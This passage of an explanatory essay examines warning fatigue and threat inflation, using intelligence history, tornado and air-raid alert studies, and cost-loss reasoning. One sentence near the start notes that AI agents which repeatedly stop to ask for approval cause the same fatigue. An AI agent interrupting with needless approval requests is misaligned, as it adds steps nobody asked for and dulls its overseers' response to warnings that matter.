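# Warning fatigue and threat inflation in repeated intelligence alerts

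## What an intelligence warning is, and why most warnings prove false

An intelligence warning is a message that tells someone who can act that a harmful event may be coming. Most of the time, the event does not follow. In the first months of the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute, so a run of warnings about it seemed wrong. Some of these warnings came from the deputy to Admiral Canaris, the head of German military intelligence. The deputy was informing the Dutch military attaché in Berlin, and his warnings were accurate when he gave them. When Germany attacked on 10 May 1940, neither the French nor the Dutch had put their forces on alert. In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), Cynthia Grabo attributes the disbelief that met the last warning to the earlier ones.

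Warning fatigue occurs when leaders who have heard many warnings respond less than the record of those warnings justifies. In threat inflation, the people who warn describe a threat as more likely, more severe or closer than their evidence supports. The same problems now arise with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf) that repeatedly stop to ask for approval. Underlying all of this is the rarity of the events being warned about, which means that even a service with good sources and careful analysts can find that nothing follows the great majority of its warnings.

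### From raw report to decision

Warning became a speciality in American intelligence in the late 1940s. Around the time of the Soviet blockade of Berlin, analysts began to list the things a foreign state might do before it started a war, such as mobilising or moving units out of their home stations. Each item on the list was an indicator, and evidence that it was happening was an indication. Grabo, who spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the Department of Defense, thinks "indication" is a good word for such evidence because it means a symptom, never a certainty. North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 caught the agencies largely by surprise. Within weeks, an interagency Watch Committee, which lasted twenty-five years, was meeting every week to review the indications and report to the highest officials.

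The path from evidence to decision has changed less than the technology. Collectors gather raw reports from technical systems, agents and the press. Watch officers, on duty around the clock, read the reports as they arrive and pass anything abnormal to analysts who know the subject. The analysts judge what it means and send their judgement, in a briefing or a written estimate, to the principal, the person they work for and who has the authority to decide. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a study for the US National Intelligence University, cites a CIA account that calls this sequence a "fragile chain of warning" because a break at any link can be enough to cause failure.

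In a crisis that builds over weeks, there is usually so much raw material that it can overwhelm the analysts, and Grabo therefore disagrees that most failures come from the first link, a lack of information. Once people know that a crisis is on, reports pour in from sources of unknown reliability, including foreign governments, helpful citizens, psychics, cranks and the adversary's own disinformation service. Analysts can neither confirm nor refute much of this material. Two reports that seem to support each other may come from the same informant. Some of the many rumours are true, so somebody has to investigate them. Even good evidence can mislead, because analysts who see many signs of an attack may doubt that one is coming, reasoning that an enemy who wanted surprise would hide them better.

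Analysts also cannot wait until the evidence is clear, because tomorrow may be too late. Euan Davis, in *A Watchman for All Seasons*, quotes Allen Dulles, a former head of the CIA, on the duty to sound the alarm while the cloud in the sky is still no larger than a hand. An alarm that early rests on thin evidence, and Grabo observes that people with rigorous academic training may find it harder than others do to give a judgement at that point. The principal often receives only a general impression of the evidence, put together from memory by people who had no time to go back to their files.

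Then the principal has to take it in. A warning is useless if it stays in an analyst's head. Grabo thinks it is also useless if the principal doesn't recognise it as a warning or lacks enough confidence in the people who gave it. Proctor repeats a retort that others attribute to Henry Kissinger: "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." Most writers on the subject add that a warning succeeds only if it leads to action. The handbook of the Defense Warning Network, the US military's warning organisation, requires only that a good warning enable a decision, which may be to do nothing. This lower standard is more sensible for frequent warnings, because a principal who weighs a small danger and decides not to pay for protection has not ignored the warning.

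Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposes grading warnings by degree instead of as successes or failures, with separate grades for three things: the quality of the analysis, how well the warning was communicated within the organisation, and how receptive decision-makers were. Warning fatigue falls under the third, and can make a warning fail even when analysts got it right and delivered it on time.

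### Strategic and tactical warning

Jack Davis distinguishes tactical from strategic warning in *Strategic Warning* (2003), a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center. Tactical warning aims to establish when, where and how an adversary will carry out a specific attack. Strategic warning relies mostly on inference and concerns a change in the level or character of a threat, well before there are signs of any particular attack, so that officials can decide how far to prepare.

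*(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) traces how the meanings of "tactical warning" and "strategic warning" have changed. During the Cold War, tactical warning meant notice that the enemy had already begun hostilities, given at any time between the launch of an attack and its arrival. More recent writers define tactical warning as coming days to weeks ahead and strategic warning as coming six months to two years ahead. Others separate the two by how broad the threat is or how senior the recipient is. In the 2024 monograph, Proctor recommends phasing out both terms.

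Jack Davis's distinction between tactical and strategic warnings is still useful because the two kinds fail differently. A tactical warning usually has a date, so if nothing happens by then, everyone can see that it was false. A strategic warning has no date, which makes it hard to prove false but also lets an official put off acting on it for years without appearing to reject it. Davis compares the official who receives a strategic warning to a homeowner who cannot know which night a burglar will come. The homeowner can still install lights, better locks and an alarm, if he is willing to pay for them without being sure there will ever be a burglary.

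Analysts are least able to predict the date of an attack. Grabo's account of what she calls the cry-wolf syndrome mainly concerns timing. The most visible preparations, large movements of combat troops, may be complete well before the supplies are in place, so a warning based on them comes too early. The attacker may then wait for late units, better weather or dry ground. He may change the date because he fears it has leaked. If he still hopes to get what he wants through threats or negotiation, he may keep his forces ready for months. He can also plant a false date, which Grabo considers one of the easiest deceptions.

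Better collection and sharper analysts lead to earlier first warnings, which leave a longer period in which nothing happens and the service looks foolish. In Korea in 1950, the Chinese intervened late and then delayed their counteroffensive, which encouraged a false confidence that they would not attack at all. Grabo does not see holding warnings back as a remedy, since a service cannot stay silent on the chance that the enemy will change his mind. She asks principals to learn from the historical cases that a delay is no reason to relax. The opposite risk is warning too late, which "is not warning, it is entertainment," according to John Bird, a former National Intelligence Officer for Warning whom Proctor quotes.

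### Four outcomes, and two ways to count false alarms

In any given week, a service either warns or stays silent, and an attack either follows or does not, which makes four possible outcomes. A warning before an attack is a hit, and silence before an attack is a miss. Silence when no attack follows is a correct silence, which goes unnoticed. A warning followed by no attack or other harm is a false alarm. Calling it that does not imply that giving the warning was a mistake. The warnings of early 1940 were false alarms in this sense, although the informant had his facts right. A warning that leads the defenders to prepare and the attacker to call off the attack is also a false alarm.

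The false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate are often confused. The **false alarm ratio** is the share of warnings that no event follows. The **false alarm rate** is the share of quiet periods in which the service warns anyway. The principal experiences the ratio because he or she sees only the warnings. An engineer testing the system would probably start with the rate.

Even specialists confuse the false alarm ratio with the false alarm rate. *False alarms and close calls* (2007), by Barnes and colleagues, reports that no tornado followed 76% of the tornado warnings the US National Weather Service issued in 2003. The paper called this figure a rate, but it is a ratio, and a *Corrigendum* (2009) titled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?" returned to the terms. The Weather Service can watch storms form on radar, yet its goal for 2010 was only to lower the figure to 70%.

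### Why rarity makes most warnings false

Suppose that an attack occurs in one week in 500, and that a service warns before 90% of attacks and in only 5% of quiet weeks. The numbers are invented, and kind to the service. Over 10,000 weeks, a span long enough to give whole numbers, the outcomes are these:

| | Attack follows | No attack follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service warns | 18 hits | 499 false alarms | 517 |
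| Service stays silent | 2 misses | 9,481 correct silences | 9,483 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

An attack follows 18 of the 517 warnings, which is 3.5%, or roughly one in 29. The same result comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(attack | warning) = (0.9 × 0.002) / (0.9 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.998) ≈ 0.035

The same service has a false alarm rate of 5% and a false alarm ratio of 96.5% because the base rate, the frequency of attacks before anyone looks at the evidence, is so low. There are 499 quiet weeks for every week with an attack, so false warnings in 5% of the quiet weeks far outnumber correct warnings, even though the service warns of a large share of attacks.

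A warning from this service is still informative. It raises the probability of an attack about seventeenfold, from 0.2% to 3.5%, while the absence of a warning lowers it to about 0.02%. But the principal sees about 28 false warnings for each true one, and does not feel the rise in probability.

Even if the service warned before every attack, the share of its warnings that came true would rise only from 3.5% to 3.9%. For half its warnings to come true while it still caught 90% of attacks, it would have to give false alarms in fewer than one quiet week in 500, instead of one in 20. It is not clear that any amount of diligence could achieve that rate with the sort of evidence Grabo describes.

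The service could simply warn less often. Every service has a warning threshold, whether or not anyone has written it down: the probability of harm above which it issues a warning. Raising the threshold removes false alarms. It also removes some hits, because an attack whose preparations left only faint traces looks much like an ordinary quiet week with some noise in it. To see how many, suppose that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve in quiet weeks, and a second bell curve of the same width, shifted upwards, in weeks before an attack. This is the usual textbook assumption. Fitted to the service above, it gives:

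| Warning threshold | Attacks missed | False alarms in 10,000 weeks | Warnings that an attack follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 10% | 499 | 3.5% |
| 1% | 18% | 219 | 7% |
| 2.4% | 27% | 100 | 13% |
| 19% | 57% | 10 | 47% |

The top row is the original service. Its threshold is far below 3.5% because the threshold marks the weakest warning it will send, and many of its warnings are stronger. Nearly half of the warnings in the bottom row come true, and principals would no doubt think highly of that service, but it misses more than half of the attacks.

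### When a warning that is probably false deserves action

Where to set the threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The standard tool for this is the cost-loss rule. Let C be the cost of protection, L the loss that protection would prevent, and p the probability of the event. Anyone who protects pays C for certain. Anyone who does not protect loses, on average, p × L. Protection is therefore the cheaper course whenever p × L is greater than C, or

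p > C / L

If the loss is 100 times the cost of acting, the principal should act on any warning with a probability above 1%. The 3.5% warning is well above that threshold, although it will usually prove false. Acting on all 517 warnings costs 517 units and prevents 18 losses of 100 units each, saving 1,800. If the loss were only 20 times the cost, the threshold would be 5%, and the principal should not act on the 3.5% warning.

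The rule also picks out the best row of the table. With a loss of 100 and a cost of 1, the principal's spending on protection and losses from missed attacks over 10,000 weeks total about 717, 598, 663 and 1,149 units for the four thresholds, from lowest to highest. Never protecting would bring the total to 2,000. The total is lowest at the 1% threshold, which equals C / L, even though 93% of warnings at that threshold are false alarms. Raising the threshold to eliminate most of those false alarms would increase the total.

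Weather forecasters have reached the same conclusion. The Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research (CAWCR), in its guide to checking forecasts, accepts that deliberately forecasting a rare event too often, such as fog at an airport, may be justified when a miss is expensive, even if this produces many false alarms. Grabo gives the example of Pearl Harbor. She thinks that a judgement in early December 1941 that there was even a 10% chance of a Japanese attack there would probably have led the Navy to disperse the fleet. Under the cost-loss rule, dispersing it at that probability would have been right if doing so prevented losses of more than ten times its cost, and moving ships out of a harbour costs little compared with losing them.

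Whether a warning justifies action depends on the action being considered. A warning may be strong enough to justify moving some ships or flying more reconnaissance but far too weak to justify general mobilisation, which is ruinously expensive, alarms the public and may provoke the attack it was meant to meet.

This does not justify warning of everything. Grabo rejects as "totally erroneous" the suggestion that warning analysts should always report the worst case, which would spare them difficult judgements. She says a service that did so would lose all credibility. The cost-loss rule also needs a probability, p, which an analyst who always reports the worst case does not supply. Jack Davis, by contrast, wants analysts to choose their subjects more by how much damage a threat could do than by how likely it is, and to judge strategic warning by the damage it limits rather than by how often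 its predictions come true.

In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a short essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a boy calls out that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come running, find no wolf, and conclude that he is an alarmist. The next day he calls again and only some of them come. On the third day nobody comes, and a wolf eats them all. The boy made no error on any of the three days. The probability he gave was low, but high enough to act on given the harm a wolf could do.

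Only a long record can show that such a boy is wrong. If his 5% estimate is exactly right, his first two calls will both be false alarms nine times out of ten, and there is about an even chance that his first thirteen all will be. Villagers who stop believing him after two have learned almost nothing about his judgement. The essay applies this reasoning to pandemics, treating the scares over SARS and H1N1 as the false alarms that came before COVID-19. The reasoning still holds, but H1N1 is a poor example because it did become a pandemic in 2009, though a milder one than many had feared.

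One reader objected that the essay conflates two different boys. One announces every day that there is a 5% chance of a wolf that evening. The other shouts that there is a wolf whenever he thinks the chance is at least 5%. The villagers misunderstand the first boy if they panic, but they would understandably stop listening to the second, just as people ignore car alarms that go off too readily. This is a good objection, and it applies beyond the parable, because a warning threshold can be correct under the cost-loss rule and still do no good if nobody responds.

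The rule treats each warning as a separate bet. It is valid only if acting on one warning leaves the response to the next one unchanged, and there are reasons to doubt that. Jack Davis lists officials' memory of warnings that proved false among the things that make them reject or delay protective measures, next to the other calls on their attention and the fear of paying for a defence that turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose that each false alarm does some further harm, K, by making the principal slower to act next time. A warning is then worth giving only if p × L exceeds C plus (1 − p) × K, which moves the threshold up to

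p > (C + K) / (L + K)

If the loss is still 100 times the cost of protection and K is five times that cost, the threshold rises from 1% to 5.7%, and the 3.5% warning no longer qualifies. That warning stops being worth giving once K exceeds about 2.6 times the cost of protection. If K is close to zero, the simple rule still holds and the service should keep warning, even if people say they are tired of warnings. K depends on how people behave after a false alarm, so its value has to come from experiments.

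## How repeated alarms lose their effect: discounting and fatigue

The size of K, the harm that a false alarm does to later warnings, depends on why people stop responding. In **rational discounting**, people trust a source less because its repeated false alarms show that it is probably less reliable than they first thought. In **warning fatigue**, people respond less than the source's record justifies because they have had too many alerts or spent too long under them. The term "cry-wolf effect" covers any fall in response that earlier false alarms cause, whether or not the fall is justified.

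An intelligence service needs to know whether its principal is discounting its warnings or is fatigued by them. If the principal is discounting them, the service has to improve its record or give better reasons for believing the latest warning. Fatigue may require it to send fewer warnings or end them sooner, even if its warnings are perfectly accurate.

### What ten false alarms should teach

Suppose that a principal starts to receive warnings from a new source. The principal gives even odds that the source is good, so that 20% of its warnings come true, or poor, so that only 2% do. The chance that the first warning is true is therefore 11%. Ten warnings arrive and all ten are false. A good source would produce such a run about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and a poor source about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Bayes' theorem gives:

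P(good | ten false alarms) = (0.5 × 0.8¹⁰) / (0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 0.12

The chance that the next warning is true is now 0.12 × 20% + 0.88 × 2%, or about 4%. The same calculation for other runs gives:

| False alarms in a row | Chance that the source is good | Chance that the next warning is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% |
| 1 | 45% | 10% |
| 5 | 27% | 7% |
| 10 | 12% | 4% |
| 20 | 2% | 2% |

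After ten false alarms, the principal is right to have lost most of his or her trust in the source, but may still have reason to act. When the loss is 100 times the cost of protection, the cost-loss rule requires a warning to have only a 1% chance of being true. The eleventh warning still has a 4% chance, so a principal who ignores it is not merely discounting. If the loss is only 20 times the cost, however, the threshold is 5%, and discounting alone justifies giving up after the eighth false alarm. Identifying fatigue from inaction therefore requires knowing the ratio of loss to cost.

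In the example, the chance that a warning is true also can't fall below 2%, because even the poor source is right that often. But a principal might suspect that the source is a fabricator whose warnings never come true. If the three possibilities start out equally likely, the chance that the next warning is true drops below 1% after about twenty false alarms. The principal is then right to stop acting on the warnings, even if the loss would be 100 times the cost of acting.

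### How to tell discounting from fatigue

One way to test for fatigue is to compare two groups whose alerts have been equally accurate, but one of which has received many more. A weaker response in that group suggests fatigue only if people in both groups have already heard so many alerts that they learn little about the source from a few more. Otherwise, the number of alerts can itself be a reason to trust the source less. Twenty false alarms and no hits should leave less trust than ten false alarms and no hits, although the false alarm ratio is 100% in both cases.

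The reverse comparison holds the number of alerts constant and varies their accuracy. More accurate alerts will get a stronger response from people who are discounting, but not from people who are only tired.

A true warning also helps to separate discounting from fatigue. In the example, one hit after ten false alarms raises the chance that the source is good from 12% to 57%, and the next warning becomes more believable than the first one was. Someone who is discounting should therefore start heeding the source again at once, while someone worn out by alerts has no particular reason to. Discounting should also apply only to the source that gave the false alarms, whereas a tired person may start to ignore every source.

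Before applying any of these tests, researchers have to rule out more ordinary explanations. People may have already left the area or found a closer shelter, or the danger may have receded.

### Alarms in the laboratory

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, did the founding experiments and described them in *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984). He threatened people with painful shocks and then cancelled the threat. *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a magazine account of this research in Nautilus, reports that he found every false alarm made the warning system less credible. This is good evidence that false alarms damage trust, but it does not show that people overreact to them, because anyone who followed Bayes' theorem would also trust the system a little less each time.

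Later experimenters measured what people did as well as what they believed. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and sounded aircraft cockpit alarms while they worked. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the reliability they expected, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered all or none. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss's 1993 dissertation, the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also modestly changed how often students responded.

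Psychologists call this habit probability matching, and it is a bad way to handle alarms. Suppose a quarter of 100 alarms are true and nobody can tell which. Count each response as a loss of 1 unit and each missed true alarm as a loss of 10. Answering every alarm loses 100 units, and answering none loses 250. Matching means answering 25, which loses about 213 units, 25 from the responses and 188 from the true alarms missed. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, cite research that treats matching as an instinctive response that people make even when it reduces their total reward.

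Matching matters for intelligence warnings because someone can judge a source correctly and still do far too little. Only 3.5% of the 517 warnings from the service in the previous section came true. A principal who matched that figure would act on about 18 warnings and could expect to catch fewer than one of the 18 attacks that followed. The error lies in how the principal acts on a correct belief, and it differs from fatigue because it doesn't depend on the number of alarms.

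Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007), asked student pilots to perform a tracking task that stood in for flying while a cockpit display alerted them to possible conflicts with other aircraft. When the experimenters made the alerts more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with them less and did better at the tracking. Ignoring a poor alarm frees attention for other work, which is a gain if that work matters.

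An online experiment by Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) shows that distrust of forecasts can also make people take more precautions. Participants received ten seasonal forecasts one after another and could spend points on protection. They spent less when the forecasts were prone to false alarms than when they were accurate. When the forecasts often missed extreme seasons, participants spent more, whether or not the latest forecast contained a warning, because they had stopped believing the reassuring ones. Fatigue would not make people buy extra protection, so the extra spending looks like a result of discounting.

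### Tornado warnings

The false alarm ratio of American tornado warnings varies considerably from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter used this variation to compare casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, holding other factors constant. They estimated that where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

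Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size on casualties. They concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms. In the cost-loss rule, K is large enough here to cancel the gain from a lower warning threshold. But they inferred from the casualties that people were ignoring warnings, and did not observe anyone doing so.

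In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) compared what people did during 17 weather events, most of them tornadoes, with their county's false alarm ratio for the preceding three years. They completed 804 telephone interviews with households between 2008 and 2010, within weeks of the events. People in counties with a higher ratio were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimate that a ratio ten percentage points higher is associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

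People did not know their county's false alarm ratio. Asked how frequent false alarms were in their area on a scale from 1 to 10, 64.8% answered 1 or 2, although most of the areas had ratios above 50%. In the regressions, the actual ratio did not predict the perceived one, and the perceived one did not predict what people did. If people were discounting warnings, they were relying on a record they could not report, which is possible because people learn many things they cannot put into numbers. They also disagreed about what "false alarm" means. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen, while 35% described a warning that nobody should have given.

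Another possible explanation is that the counties differed in some other way. The 804 interviews covered only 17 events, so the ratio could take at most 17 values. The regression also did not include each tornado's strength, and only 11% of the sampled phone numbers produced an interview. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution.

In a larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto found no such effect. They ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States and matched the answers to county records for 2011 to 2016. Neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people had taken protective action. The result for the number of warnings counts against fatigue as well as discounting. People who thought false alarms were more frequent were, if anything, more likely to act.

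The two surveys are hard to reconcile. The average false alarm ratio in the south-eastern counties was about 87%, and some 30% of respondents lived where every recorded warning had been false, so perhaps most respondents had already discounted warnings as much as they would. Self-reports from an online panel may also measure discounting imprecisely. Taken with the casualty data, the surveys suggest that false alarms more likely than not have a moderate effect, and they give no sign that tornado warnings are frequent enough to cause fatigue.

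### People with a second source

In 1996 the Governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha and then Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's team interviewed 271 residents of two coastal towns outside supermarkets and discount stores. Dow (1998) reported in *Crying Wolf* that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, so the false alarm had not reduced the response. About 76% did the same thing both times. Asked about the next hurricane, 21% said they would stay. Most of them thought their homes were safe, and only a few mentioned the earlier false alarms.

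This was a lenient test because Fran was the stronger storm, which could have hidden a loss of trust. A single false alarm should also have little effect on belief; in the worked example, it lowers the chance that the next warning is true from 11% to 10%. Residents had sources other than officials, too. Between 15% and 18% named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, and only 6% to 8% named the Governor's office. Dow thought that officials' credibility had suffered badly even though evacuation had not.

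Air traffic controllers can check alerts against the radar on which they watch the aircraft. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 automatic alerts of a possible collision course at five American control centres, and 47% of the alerts were false. The researchers wrote that "cry-wolf appeared to be absent." Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore true ones more often or answer them more slowly, and they had often begun to move the aircraft before the alert sounded.

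This may not hold in every control room. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers a West African system that produced 315 such alerts in eleven months, of which experts judged 313 to be false. An alert that is right half the time is worth a glance even from a busy controller, but the American data don't show how controllers would treat one that is almost always wrong.

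The people of Carnation, a small town in Washington State, cannot see the dam 16 miles upstream, so they depend solely on a siren, which gave eight false alarms in four years. The town's mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else coming. One resident said that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. She and her neighbours knew that the equipment was faulty, so their distrust was reasonable. Waiting may still be unwise, because they would have at most an hour to get out.

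### Air raid alerts in Ukraine

The best evidence for fatigue comes from Ukraine. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, matched more than 3,000 air raid alerts between March and September 2022 with location signals from 17 million mobile devices, about 60% of the connected population. They measured how far people moved each minute, starting ten minutes before each alert and ending thirty minutes after it. In the first months, people moved quickly and far, but by July to September they moved much less.

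The researchers then considered two explanations for the decline other than fatigue. People might have been going down to a cellar instead of across town, but the devices' altitude, which had dropped after alerts in March and April, hardly changed after alerts in the summer. People might also have been following the "rule of two walls", staying indoors with at least two masonry walls between themselves and the street. But the decline was almost the same among devices that were at least 100 metres from home or on the move throughout.

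To test for discounting, Van Dijcke and colleagues split the alerts by how many recent alerts in the same area had been false. If people were discounting, their response should have fallen less where the alerts had been more accurate, but it fell just as much. The researchers also split the alerts by how long people in the area had spent under alarm over the previous 21 days. In March and April this made no difference. Later, the response fell further where people had spent longer under alarm, although the researchers call the extra decline marginal in their closing discussion.

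This comes close to the comparison that the distinction requires, and by the summer most Ukrainians had heard so many alerts that a few more would have taught them little about accuracy. But some doubt remains, because people can also discount true alerts. A missile can land somewhere in a region and leave nearly everyone there unhurt, so people who have come through dozens of true alerts have learned that their own risk from each is small. A local count of false alarms would not detect this kind of discounting. The study uses "normalization to risk" as another name for alert fatigue. It also reports that the response roughly halved with every 275 kilometres of distance from the front line, even within one alert region, which suggests that people were judging their personal danger.

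The other doubt concerns the burden of sheltering, which takes people away from sleep and work. The tenth hour in a week is probably harder to bear than the first. Under the cost-loss rule, a higher C raises the probability at which it makes sense to take shelter. Some of the decline may therefore reflect reasonable decisions by people who believed the sirens.

Whether or not it was reasonable for people to respond less to the alerts over time, lives were lost as a result. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that people's response to the alerts prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 casualties, equal to 35% to 45% of those that occurred. They estimate that a response as strong as the early one would have prevented a further 8% to 15% of the casualties. Both figures assume that movement protected people in the later months as it had in the first. The decline in response was partly reversible. People's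 response to the local alerts rose by about half when the government added nationwide warnings about credible intelligence of Russian attacks.

### More recent phone alerts

*Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues, 2025) later used similar data, with less decisive results. It followed 580,000 devices during the February 2024 wildfires around Valparaíso, Chile. Within an hour and a half of the first alert, connections to phone towers in the warned areas fell by 80%. The first alert of the next day had no visible overall effect. The paper suggests alert fatigue as the reason, but many people had already left, and those who had stayed or returned had a day's experience of where the fire was. The alerts had not been false either. High-income areas did respond again to the second day's messages, which is hard to explain if repetition alone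 was the problem.

*Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026) covers a 2025 earthquake near Marmara Ereğlisi in Turkey. People who received an alert but felt no shaking were not especially likely to rate it unhelpful. People objected much more to alerts that came after the shaking. This suggests that the public forgives a single false alarm more readily than a late alert, but a rating after one alert is weak evidence of how people would respond to the tenth.

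Some people switch alerts off instead of just ignoring them. An article in Risques Infos, a French periodical on risk, reports that Americans tend to disable emergency alerts on their phones more where the authorities send more alerts about abducted children, though not always. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings, worries in Nautilus that someone who has had too many missing-person alerts may turn the system off and then miss a tornado warning. People can't judge the accuracy of tornado warnings from missing-person alerts, so this would be fatigue by the definition used here. The harm also differs from that of a weaker response, because someone who has opted out doesn't receive the warning and so can't weigh it.

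### From the public to senior officials

None of these studies observed senior officials deciding whether to act on intelligence. The most important difference is that officials can question the source of a warning. They can ask what the evidence is, whether it comes from the same informant as last time and what has changed since. Because the answers concern the present warning, the record of earlier ones should matter less. The closest comparison is the American controllers, who showed no cry-wolf effect.

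That comparison makes officials seem better placed than they are, because controllers look at the radar themselves, while officials depend on what analysts bring them. Asking questions also takes time and interest. Officials who have grown tired of a subject will probably ask fewer questions, and so lose the one advantage they have over residents listening to a siren.

Officials also get worse feedback than people under tornado warnings, who know within the hour whether a tornado struck them and still misjudge how often the warnings are false. Officials who receive undated strategic warnings can seldom count hits and false alarms as the worked example requires. They are likely to discount warnings based on a few memorable cases and the briefer's reputation.

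Mobilising an army is also far more burdensome than going down to a cellar, which loses a family some sleep. Ten false alarms may be enough to make not mobilising the correct decision, and in that case an observer who blamed fatigue would be wrong. The same 4% warning would still justify a small precaution. If an official stops approving even small precautions, fatigue becomes a more plausible explanation.

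Averages are also less useful when there are very few decision-makers. If one student in ten ignores every alarm or answers every one, a safety engineer can plan for the other nine. But a country may have only one person with the authority to act, and its warning service has to deal with that person's habits. A change of officials offers a rough test of whether discounting or fatigue explains a weak response. A successor who knows the source's record has the same reasons to discount its warnings but has not sat through them. If the response recovers when the new official takes over, fatigue in the old one is the more likely explanation.

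## Threat inflation: why those who warn overstate

Principals have a further reason to discount a warning if they suspect threat inflation, meaning that the people who gave it exaggerated the danger. Threat inflation is easily confused with a low warning threshold, because both produce many false alarms.

The service whose warnings came true 3.5% of the time is inflating the threat if it tells the principal that the chance of an attack is 35%, but not if it says 3.5%. In both cases, 499 of its 517 warnings are false alarms, so the false alarm ratio can't be used to tell whether it is inflating the threat. That requires comparing the stated probabilities with the outcomes. If the chance really were 35% each time, about 181 attacks would follow the 517 warnings, instead of 18. Most warnings contain no number, though, and then the only test is to compare the wording with the evidence behind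 it.

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, lists four signs of inflation. The claims may go beyond anything disinterested experts would find plausible. The people making them may assert the worst case on many largely unrelated questions, which honest analysis would rarely lead to. They may examine reassuring evidence more harshly than alarming evidence. Or they may argue in a circle, as when American officials treated Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence that he had weapons of mass destruction, and the weapons as evidence of his hostility. The pattern of worst-case claims is probably the most useful sign for outsiders, who can spot it without secret evidence.

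Thrall and Cramer's edited volume (2009) defines threat inflation as an effort by elites to create more concern than disinterested analysis would justify. This definition implies intent, but people can also overstate a threat sincerely. Woocher (2008), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, points out that people remember the one coup that happened better than the twenty that might have happened but did not. Describing a future event in detail also makes it seem more likely. In research by Philip Tetlock that Woocher cites, experts who had worked through several scenarios gave them probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Analysts whose job is to imagine disasters are especially exposed to this bias. Woocher thinks the biases together push analysts towards overestimating risk, but calls this conclusion far from definitive because some of them can work in either direction.

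### The forms it takes

The simplest way to overstate a probability is to leave out the doubts. In September 2002 President Bush stated as a fact that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. Kaufmann contrasts this with a Defense Intelligence Agency report then in circulation that found "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was producing or stockpiling chemical weapons.

A warning can overstate how much harm an attack would do without overstating how likely it is. In 2008, Michael Chertoff, then Secretary of Homeland Security, called terrorism a "significant existential" threat to the United States, according to *Terrorism and Counterterrorism Since 9/11*. In *Simplicity and Spook*, the political scientist John Mueller (2005) quotes a similar claim made in 2003 by the country's most senior general, that an attack killing 10,000 people would "do away with our way of life". Mueller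 replies that about 40,000 Americans die on the roads every year. He also objects to putting chemical weapons in the same category as nuclear ones. A congressional study estimated that a ton of the nerve gas sarin, delivered perfectly over a crowded area, would kill between 3,000 and 8,000 people, and only a tenth as many in sunshine or a moderate wind.

Warnings can also exaggerate how soon a threat will arrive. Mueller recalls in *Is There Still a Terrorist Threat?* that in May 2004 the Attorney General, John Ashcroft, warned that al-Qaeda could "hit hard" in the next few months and that 90% of the arrangements for an attack were complete. No such attack came. A claim like Ashcroft's is at least easy to check afterwards, whereas vaguer claims are harder to test. In August 2002 Vice President Cheney said, without giving a date, that Saddam Hussein would acquire nuclear weapons "fairly soon".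 The CIA thought at the time that Iraq needed at least four to eight years to produce the material for a weapon.

Counting one source several times can inflate a threat even if every report is carefully worded. Suppose, as before, that an attack occurs in one week in 500, and that one kind of report is 18 times as likely to arrive before an attack as in a quiet week. One such report raises the chance of an attack from 0.2% to 3.5%. Two independent reports raise it to 39%, and three to 92%. If all three come from the same informant, the right figure is still 3.5%, but an analyst who doesn't know that will tell the principal that an attack is almost certain.

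Citing a second agency can make one report look like two. According to Kaufmann, a White House official working on the 2003 State of the Union address asked a CIA expert to confirm a report that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The expert said the report was not credible. The official then asked whether the speech could attribute it to British intelligence. The CIA had already told the British that it did not believe the report, but the expert agreed that the British had once made it, and the speech cited them.

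### Why an office would overstate

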